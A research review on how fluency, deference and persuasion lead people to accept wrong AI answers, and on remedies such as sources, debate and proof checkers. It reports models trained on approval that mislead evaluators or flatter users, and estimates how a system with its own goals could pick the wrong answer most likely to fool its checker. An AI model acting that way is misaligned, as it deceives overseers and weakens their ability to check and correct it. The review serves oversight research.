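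The omissions could still matter to an overseer who reads only the final version. Place names and sums of money usually survived, but hedges, quotations and percentages tended to disappear within a few steps. For example, "The budget is likely to increase" could become "the budget will increase". Even a careful reader of the second sentence could not tell that the original writer was unsure.

### How much of this is due to fluency?

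People could accept a fluent AI answer for reasons other than its fluency: they expect the AI to be right, the answer appears before they have finished thinking, and accepting it lets them avoid work.

Deference to AI probably explains a good deal of people's misplaced trust in its output. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, participants who saw only answers read almost no prose, but they still overestimated their scores by 1.74 problems, compared with 2.44 for those who saw full traces. Some of that may be overconfidence they would have had without AI. A study by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Koch describes, gives clearer evidence because it found an effect that the wording of the advice cannot explain. Simply knowing that advice came from an AI could lead people to rely on it too much in risky decisions, even when it conflicted with other information or their own interests.

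Anchoring would pull people towards an answer just because they had seen it. In the last of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, the advice appeared automatically. With no money at stake, the share of questions that people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%. The drop was similar when people had to ask for advice, so they do not have to seek out an answer to be influenced by it. But they may also have trusted the automatic advice, so the result does not isolate anchoring. Labelling the same answers as random guesses would separate anchoring from trust, because people would have no reason to defer to the answers.

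The confidence that an AI expresses may have a similar effect. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, also described by Koch, people's confidence in their own judgements moved towards the AI's expressed confidence. The change persisted after the AI was removed.

Of the possible explanations, low effort best fits who is most affected. Shaw and Nave found more surrender among people who get less enjoyment from thinking, score lower on tests of fluid intelligence and trust AI more. Koch cites a survey of 319 knowledge workers in which those who trusted AI more reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported more. These are correlations, and people who trust AI may check less because they think checking is unnecessary. If laziness were the whole explanation, payment should have had a larger effect in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues,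 although ten cents may have been too little to make people try hard.

The evidence that fluency itself misleads people is suggestive but indirect. Steyvers and colleagues changed the length of explanations, Fernandes and colleagues changed the amount of reasoning shown, and Ghafouri and Ferrara's rewriting changed content and tone, so people in each study might have been responding to something other than ease of reading. Fernandes and colleagues propose varying the fluency of reasoning traces while keeping their length fixed. If people accepted the same wrong answer more often when the same argument was easier to read, ease would be the likely cause. The earlier failures to replicate the effects of print and concrete wording are a reason not to assume that result.

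Shaw and Nave also suggest that awkward or surprising output might prompt people to think harder. Attempts to improve reasoning with hard-to-read print offer little support for the idea that awkwardness helps. Surprise may be different, because an answer that conflicts with what a person expected gives them a specific reason for doubt.

Models newer than those used in these experiments make fewer mistakes. That gives people more reason to defer to them, but may not make people better at finding the remaining mistakes. Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and that people's resolution is still 0.59. An overseer who looked up the 200 least convincing answers would find about 15 of the 50 errors, compared with about 10 if they looked up 200 at random.

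## Could a superhuman AI system exploit these cues?

No experiment has tested whether an AI system more capable than its overseers would exploit fluency or the feeling of rightness. The nearest evidence, from weaker models and persuasion experiments, suggests that such a system could get people to accept some wrong answers, though not necessarily by making the answers easier to read.

An AI system could come to exploit these cues in three ways. Developers who train a system on human approval may reward whatever sounds right, without anyone intending to mislead. A person or organisation may use a system to persuade others. Or the system may have goals of its own that it can advance by getting people to accept its output. The evidence is strongest for deliberate persuasion by people and weakest for a system with its own goals.

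### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training adjusts the first model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If raters favour answers that are easier to read, training rewards readability as well as accuracy.

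Suppose an overseer scores each answer by adding its quality to its fluency. The two are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If the overseer scored quality alone and picked the best of 100 answers, its quality would be about 2.5 above the mean, on average. The sum of quality and fluency has a standard deviation of √2, so the best total is about 3.5 above the mean, on average. Quality and fluency each contribute half of that, or about 1.8. Quality still improves a good deal, but an overseer who mistook the total for quality would think it had improved twice as much as it did.

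More generally, if fluency counts *w* times as much as quality, the gain in quality is 2.5/√(1 + *w*²) and the gain in fluency is *w* times as large.

| Weight of fluency relative to quality | Gain in quality | Gain in fluency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0 |
| One-tenth | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| Equal | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Three times | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Only fluency affects the choice | 0 | 2.5 |

The last row applies when quality cannot improve, for example because all 100 answers are wrong, or when the overseer cannot see how the answers differ in quality. The second case would be more common with a system more capable than its overseers, because more of its work would be too hard for them to check. Real training changes a model gradually instead of picking from finished answers, so the numbers are only an illustration.

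Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of this problem in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models either to answer questions about long passages or to write programs, and paid people to judge the results. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and its supporting argument against the passage, or ten minutes to check a program, which they could run on their own tests. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The evaluators also accepted more of the wrong outputs.

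| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Passages, reward model trained on general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

On the passages, training seems to have increased coherence. Arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. But the wrong programs became harder to read. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code fell back on a few simple tests, which the programs passed. Training on approval may therefore favour whatever gets past evaluators, even if it is sometimes less fluent.

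In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results. The code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left. The reward model, which predicted human judgements during training, was never given the passages. Training could therefore do little to make the answers more accurate, but it could still make the arguments more convincing, as in the last row of the selection example.

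Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the two passage settings with the full text and a newer model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately, because human raters cannot check everything either. That reasoning fits work that is too hard to check, but not ordinary training, in which a developer would want the model to see the text it has to answer questions about.

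The re-examination has gaps too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the 28% of answers that were still wrong had become more convincing. They also did not retrain the programming model, even though about a third of its prompts had been cut short and a tight length limit may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read. They consider the general risk plausible but think the original experiment exaggerated it.

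*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in a simulated shop, where an AI assistant advised buyers who could see only the prices. The table shows how often the assistant said the cheapest product had the feature the buyer wanted, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

| What the assistant's information showed | Before training | After training |
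|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

If half of the products have the feature and the assistant always has that information, a positive answer is 88% likely to be true before training and only 59% likely afterwards. Liang and colleagues' estimates of the model's internal beliefs suggest that it mostly stopped reporting the facts rather than losing track of them. But the training rewarded good news, so the experiment provides little evidence about fluency. It also used small models and an unusually narrow goal.

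Something like this has happened in a commercial product. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. The paper also cites evidence that human raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Chandna and colleagues attribute the known cases in commercial products to ratings by ordinary users rather than by paid annotators.

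In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about their political opinions and then edit versions generated by current AI models. Other people rated both versions without knowing which was which. On 100-point scales, they rated the AI-assisted paragraphs 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative, and the writers 7.8 points more confident. In follow-up experiments, readers trusted people with slightly more money when their paragraphs were AI-written, and found those paragraphs slightly more persuasive. Röttger and colleagues think the differences in style most likely arise because developers train models to produce what human raters prefer, but they did not test this.

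Unlike most overseers, each writer knew exactly what the text was supposed to express. They still edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and they preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. The AI versions made their opinions seem more extreme, which writers generally said they did not want. Röttger and colleagues halved this exaggeration by generating several drafts and choosing the one they predicted would distort the writer's position least. But with this correction, the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI version fell from 59% to 49%. A developer who relied on approval alone would therefore have kept the exaggeration.

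### When people use AI to persuade

Someone who wants to spread a false claim can ask a model to justify it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of such justifications on 589 Americans, who made 11,780 judgements of news headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received feedback from an AI system and could then revise their rating. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. The feedback could be honest or deceptive.

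| | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a deceptive verdict on belief | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Further effect of a deceptive explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Lies may not be inherently more persuasive, because if people already lean the right way, honest feedback can't move them as far on a five-point scale as feedback that contradicts them. The verdict alone also had more than twice the effect of the explanation, so much of the change probably came from people deferring to the AI.

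People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when a deceptive explanation did not logically support its verdict than when its logic was valid. For true headlines, invalid logic made no significant difference. People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were no harder to mislead, and those who said they knew more about a topic believed false headlines slightly more after a deceptive explanation. The researchers had selected GPT-3's better explanations, so its typical output might have been less convincing, but newer models write much better than GPT-3.

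Conversations with newer models can change political opinions as well. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues instructed 19 models to argue for positions on 707 issues in three experiments with 76,977 British adults (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). The more checkable claims a model made, the more it tended to persuade. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

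One of these changes closely resembles the selection example. At each turn, a model generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. In openly available models, this increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nobody had asked for false claims, and they seem to have been a by-product, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

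*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, chose the issues themselves and were paid to do research beforehand. The table gives each group's average effect on opinion, compared with a chat about something else, and how much larger AI's effect was.

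| Human persuaders | Effect (percentage points) | AI's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In text conversations, then, AI is already superhuman at persuasion, but fluency may not be the reason. When the researchers restricted AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the restriction and 12 with it, and its unrestricted messages averaged almost 300 words. Messages that long take more work to read, but people may treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as they trust longer explanations more. The experiments cannot separate that possibility from others,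 such as a greater chance that one of the arguments will appeal to a particular person.

People in these conversations were very poor at noticing falsehoods. Persuaders who got more facts wrong seemed hardly any more dishonest to the people they talked to (correlation 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. People's reactions would therefore give a persuader almost no reason to be accurate.

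### Repetition across many agents and channels

Repeating a claim makes people believe it more, although the gains become small after about nine exposures. In the microcredits experiment, readers became suspicious when a single speaker kept repeating a claim. Many AI agents could spread the same claim through different accounts, websites and conversations, so that no single speaker appeared to be repeating it. They could also easily reword the claim, and rewording does not remove the effect of repetition.

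The more serious error may be miscounting the sources. In the earlier example, a source favours true statements two to one. An undecided reader who hears a claim from three such sources, each deciding independently, can reasonably be 89% sure of it. If a single source made the claim and three accounts repeated it, the reader should be only 67% sure. The accounts may look the same in both cases, so even a reader who reasons well can end up 22 percentage points too confident.

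AI systems could exploit these cues without anyone intending it. An overseer might receive reports from several agents that run on the same model and share its mistakes. Their agreement would add little evidence, but each report would make the claim more familiar. An agent may also repeat a claim from another agent's report, so that a single error appears in several documents that seem to support one another.

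It is hard to say how large these effects would be, because most repetition experiments used trivia and participants usually encountered the claims in a short laboratory session or online survey. Reaching people is also difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues note that online content varies much more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is, and that websites can require users to prove who they are. An overseer is easier to reach than a voter because an overseer's job includes reading what the agents write.

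### If the system itself seeks acceptance

A system whose goals differ from those of its overseers might aim to get them to approve a plan or miss a fault. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility of such systems using persuasion on the people who audit them, but did not test it. In all of the persuasion studies, researchers chose the position and instructed the model to argue for it, so the results are evidence of models' ability to persuade, not of whether a system would have such a goal.

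Training on approval can favour only the habits that worked on raters during training. But a system trying to win acceptance could adapt to a particular overseer and to checks added after training. It could also withhold its unconvincing attempts.

We can use signal detection theory to estimate roughly what this selection could achieve. The checker in the earlier example accepts any answer that makes a strong enough impression, which includes 16% of wrong answers. Suppose a system prepares ten wrong answers whose impressions vary independently, and submits the one that will impress the checker most. The checker, applying the same standard as before, will accept that answer 82% of the time.

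No system could predict the checker's impressions perfectly. Suppose its predictions had a correlation of 0.6 with the actual impressions. If it chose from 100 wrong answers the one it predicted would seem most right, the checker would accept that answer about 73% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 40%. A crude automatic test that Wen and colleagues used had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' judgements of programs. The correlation would probably be lower among wrong programs alone, because some of the agreement came from telling right programs from wrong ones.

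These figures assume that the checker sees a single answer and judges it by impression. An overseer who could see all ten would notice that they disagreed. The consequences of a wrong answer can also expose it later, and an overseer who has caught the system once may be much harder to convince. The risk is therefore greatest for decisions that nobody can check until it is too late to reverse them.

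Overseers could try to detect deception by looking inside the model. Wen and colleagues tested one such method, which identifies flawed programs almost perfectly when researchers have deliberately trained a model to write them under certain conditions. It did little better than chance on programs from their own approval-trained model, possibly because that model contained no internal sign that its programs were wrong. If so, the method might still detect deliberate deception by a system that internally represents its answer as wrong, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

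### How strong are the objections?

Laboratory effects of fluency are small, and some have failed to replicate. In the selection example, an overseer who gives fluency a tenth of the weight of quality loses almost nothing by rewarding it. This is a good reason not to worry much about training on tasks that overseers can check well. On harder tasks, the overseer can see less of the quality, so the weight of fluency relative to quality can rise even if fluency itself has no more influence. The experiments also compared a few versions that researchers had chosen in advance, such as clear and faint print, and did not search for the most convincing wording.

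Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. But AI could persuade people who talk to it every day again before the effect fades. An AI persuading its overseer may need the effect to last only until the overseer makes a decision.

Another objection is that people distrust text they know comes from AI. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found some support for this in two experiments with 4,976 American and British participants. In the first, an "AI-generated" label lowered ratings of headlines by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for a "false" label. The AI label reduced belief in true and false headlines alike, even when a person had written them. In the second experiment,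 the label had no effect if participants were told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. Without that explanation, participants apparently assumed that AI did everything, including choosing the topic.

AI labels may have even less effect when the text contains an argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message supporting one of four little-discussed policies. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and others saw no label. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 2.0. A reduction as large as the 2.66-point reduction for headlines is therefore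 unlikely, although a smaller one is possible.

Other studies have had different results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which arguments were significantly less persuasive when labeled as coming from an AI than from a human, especially a human expert. In another, people rated an AI adviser as less competent but were just as willing to use or share its advice. Gallegos and colleagues used messages full of evidence on topics few people had strong views about, so readers may have had little reason to care who wrote them.

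Even when AI labels work, they protect people only by making them more sceptical in general. A label that reduces belief in true and false claims equally changes response bias but does not improve resolution, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Zhang and colleagues call this a "transparency penalty" because people also believe accurate text less. An overseer already knows that the text comes from AI, so a label would give them no new information.

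Rival AI systems could point out each other's errors. If they write equally well, fluency favours neither, and the overseer has to choose between them on other grounds. How well this kind of debate works depends on whether true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and on whether the rivals miss the same errors.

The most hopeful objection is that a highly capable system might persuade mainly by being right. In a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, larger models made more accurate claims than smaller ones trained in the same way. Inventing information did not make models more persuasive, so a system with plenty of accurate information may have little need to make things up. When Chandna and colleagues gave a model the text it needed, training on predicted approval made it more accurate. When a system can find the right answer and people can recognise it, accurate answers also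 win approval.

The answer that seems right to people can differ from the right answer when the right answer is unavailable, unwelcome or too hard for them to recognise. A more capable system should find the right answer more often, but some right answers would still be unwelcome, and more of them may be too hard to recognise. Greater ability may also remove some of the signs that people rely on now. Danry and colleagues' participants were less convinced by explanations with invalid logic, and Wen and colleagues' evaluators looked for familiar programming mistakes. A more capable system would make fewer such mistakes, so its remaining errors would be harder to find.

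## What helps people judge claims by more than how they feel?

Checking an AI answer can leave people more confident in it even when it is wrong. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 UK freelancers to judge 48 difficult questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and revised their estimate. They knew the model was usually but not always correct. Its actual accuracy was 75%. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate.

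On average, participants' own research raised their confidence in the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. The half who had no other help chose the right answer 74% of the time, so they would have done just as well by copying the model. The other half, who also received six questions GPT-4 had written to guide their research, scored 73%. Experts reviewed the guiding questions for the answers GPT-4 had got wrong and thought only 39% were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

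Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what people already believe. Participants seem to have counted any supporting detail in the answer's favour. Several also took finding no contradictory evidence as confirmation.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search never contradicts a right answer. If the search would expose half of all wrong answers, finding nothing should raise confidence to 86%. If it would expose only one wrong answer in ten, confidence should rise to 77%. A non-expert who spends 20 minutes researching a question about surgery is probably closer to the second case.

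A careful researcher who found nothing would therefore also become slightly more confident in some wrong answers. Everyone in the experiment who did the research had first seen the model's answer, so it is unclear how much of the rise was bias. The research also helped somewhat, because people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong.

Earlier work by Samuel Bowman and colleagues had seemed more encouraging, because people who could talk to a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on factual questions, people were right most often when they did not consult the model. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy helps only while people know things that the model does not.

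A remedy can lead people to accept fewer wrong answers by helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, or merely by making them doubt everything. To find out which, researchers also need to measure how often people accept right answers.

### Answering first

One approach is cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they can accept a suggestion. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or clicking a button.

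| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing helped people reject wrong suggestions, though when the AI was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. The averages imply that forcing reduced acceptance of right suggestions from about 72% to 67%, and of wrong ones from 64% to 48%. People became more sceptical of suggestions in general, but also better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The three kinds of forcing worked about equally well, so answering first had no clear advantage over waiting.

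Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI assistant's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving their verdict, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both.

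People prompted to look for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people prompted to consider a changed step, but no prompted group did significantly better than people given no prompt. When the analysis adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, looking for assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than having no prompt. The study gives little reason to think that such prompts help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

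Answering a question before seeing the AI's answer gives people something to compare it with, much as judging a statement's truth at first reading protects them from the later effect of repetition. But answering first helps only if people know enough to form a useful answer. Participants in a study by Recchia and colleagues gave an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes.

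### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources help even people who know little about a question, if they can understand what they find. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions with answers from a fictional AI model, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, and some with both. When people saw only the answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

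| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, so they helped people tell the two apart rather than just making them more sceptical.

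Sources might have helped more if people had used them, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. This difference may only mean that more careful people were more likely to open sources. The sources were genuine and mostly accurate, but some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, so fake or irrelevant links could do harm.

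Checking an answer also has to be easier than working it out. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong answers only when this was true. Checking an answer against a linked population table is easier than working it out, but checking one against a linked 300-page legal textbook may not be.

Contradictions within an explanation are another warning sign. One of Kim and colleagues' wrong answers claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put the populations at about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. But only three questions had contradictory explanations, and none of the right answers did. The experiment can't show whether noticing contradictions helps people tell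 right answers from wrong ones, because people might have rejected right answers with contradictory explanations just as often.

### Confidence scores and evidence displays

A system could display a confidence level with its advice instead of leaving people to find warning signs. In Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues' *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, then saw advice from a simulated AI and could change their answers. Half the advice was wrong. Each piece of advice had a label of high, medium or low confidence, which the researchers had chosen in advance.

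Seeing advice raised people's accuracy on the puzzles by 20 percentage points when correct advice was labeled high-confidence and wrong advice low-confidence, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. People tended to follow the labels in both cases, even when that meant accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference may be due to the puzzles themselves.

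Fregosi and colleagues call the first kind of label calibrated, but it also separated right advice from wrong advice perfectly, which calibration doesn't require.

Real systems cannot label answers in a way that perfectly separates right from wrong. Some of the models in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments had a resolution of 0.75. If their confidence in right and wrong answers followed normal distributions with equal spread, a cut-off halfway between the two averages would label 68% of right answers and 32% of wrong ones as high-confidence. People who followed these labels would do better than chance but still accept almost a third of the wrong answers. Labels, like wording matched to a model's confidence, can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only as far as the model's own confidence does.

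Confidence may be least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on the questions where people most need it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) compared more than 420 people with GPT-5-mini on knowledge, long documents and detecting deception. Using confidence to choose between the person's answer and the model's raised accuracy to only 69.3%, from 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of the questions, and confidence did little to identify those questions.

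Readers could also use a display that shows how many of a text's claims have support and lists the sources. When Zhang and colleagues tested one, participants rated short summaries from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). With the display, true summaries averaged 8.08 and false ones 3.93, a gap of 4.15 points. The gap was 1.66 points with a label that identified the text only as AI-written.

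In this experiment, however, the display was always right because the researchers had set it by hand. When they tested the automatic version on 200 AI answers, the chance that it scored an accurate answer above an inaccurate one was only 0.535, barely better than guessing. Counting supporting evidence did not help by itself, since popular misconceptions can also have plenty of sources. Looking for contradictions among several answers to the same question worked slightly better, at 0.60, but this method misses any mistake that the model makes every time.

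The experiment also paired false text with the display for only one topic, matcha tea, which may explain part of the gap. The experiment still suggests that readers will trust a clear display of evidence over polished prose. If they trusted the automatic version as much, that version could make them more confident without improving their resolution.

### Opposing arguments

In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each debater has a reason to expose flaws in the other's argument that a reader might miss. Researchers usually compare this with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time. The table gives the share of people who chose the right answer before and after a debate or a single adviser's argument.

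| | Debate: before | Debate: after | Single adviser: before | Single adviser: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims about COVID-19 | 63% | 70% | 61% | 60% |
| Ten scientific and technological topics | 41% | 58% | 51% | 49% |

The first row comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which also reports that the single adviser tended to raise people's confidence whether or not they were right. The second comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). People in that experiment had to choose one of two statements, so becoming more sceptical of everything could not have raised their scores. They must have become better at telling which was right.

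The evidence from Carro and colleagues is weaker than a rise of 16 points suggests. The debate group started below 50%, so its score would have improved if people had abandoned their first opinion and guessed. With 92 people reading debates and 80 questioning an adviser, the nine-point difference between the groups' final scores could easily be due to chance.

People who were more confident after a debate were more likely to be right. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, 61% chose the right answer, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident. Combining several people's judgements by vote gave the highest accuracy, up to 65%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people had already heard the main arguments.

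A single adviser who is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for testing debate and similar methods. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which many of the judges' errors arose because a human adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Such an adviser is a fair comparison for a system that may be trying to deceive its overseer, but most AI answers are sincere attempts to be right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using debate or a similar method outperformed judges advised by a leading model that could choose which answer to defend.

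Their own small test was inconclusive. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, participants who talked to GPT-3.5 got 69% of hard questions right, and those who also read its arguments for both answers got 73%. The model alone got 75%.

Xu and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, for the questions on which the model was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, which was about as accurate as the model itself. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. When the model was wrong, accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, so the method mainly helped people adopt right answers rather than catch the model's mistakes.

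Presentation still influences people when they judge a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 participants judge debates about detective stories. Changes in how one side argued moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. Participants who later explained their verdict mainly by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to name the evidence behind their decision might therefore help, but the experiment did not test that.

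It is also uncertain how well debate will work with more capable systems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues in which debate was the most successful of four oversight methods, but all four became less successful as the system being overseen grew stronger.

### Checks that do not depend on feeling

Some checks give the same result however convincing a claim feels. Adding the prices shows that the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball problem is wrong, because a 10-cent ball and a $1.10 bat cost $1.20 together, not $1.10. For long mathematical arguments, someone can write the theorem and its proof in a formal language and have a program called a proof checker test every step against fixed rules of logic. In the earlier example of a 50-step argument, a reader who checked only the steps that felt wrong would miss a bad one 40% of the time,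 while a proof checker without bugs would always reject it.

Readers of a computer-checked proof can accept the result without finding its reasoning convincing. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic reports in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) that it published the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in September 2026, and that dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher.

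But someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what it should. Suppose it said that, for any *a*, *b* and *c*, the equation *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ fails for *some*, rather than *every*, *n* greater than 2. This is easy to prove. If *a*³ + *b*³ = *c*³, then *a* and *b* are both smaller than *c*, so *a*⁴ + *b*⁴ is less than *c* × (*a*³ + *b*³), which equals *c*⁴. The equation therefore cannot hold for both *n* = 3 and *n* = 4. A checker would accept this proof, and a reader who skimmed the familiar symbols might think it settled Fermat's theorem.

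Checking one short statement is much easier than checking a long proof, but it gets harder when the statement depends on many definitions. For example, a theorem that a program is secure is only as useful as its definitions of the program, the attacker and security. A reader also needs to know whether the proof relies on unproved assumptions. Within these limits, a proof checker improves resolution more than the other remedies do, because it rejects invalid proofs without making people doubt valid ones. A theorem may still be true if the checker rejects a proof of it, since a different proof might work.

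People have to carry out most other checks themselves. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes the risk that a check passes a false claim from the risk that the person does the check incorrectly. If each risk is at most 5%, a false claim passes one check at most 10% of the time and three independent checks at most 0.1% of the time. Checks that rely on the same source are not independent.

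Many claims that overseers have to judge, such as whether a plan is wise, can't be checked decisively, but it may be possible to check parts of them. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into smaller ones, and people answered those for which its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points on questions that required searching for facts and by 25 points on questions about long passages, although there were few questions. Accuracy did not improve on three tests of detecting deception. Xu and colleagues suggest that the smaller questions concerned what a conversation was about, not whether the AI was acting deceptively.
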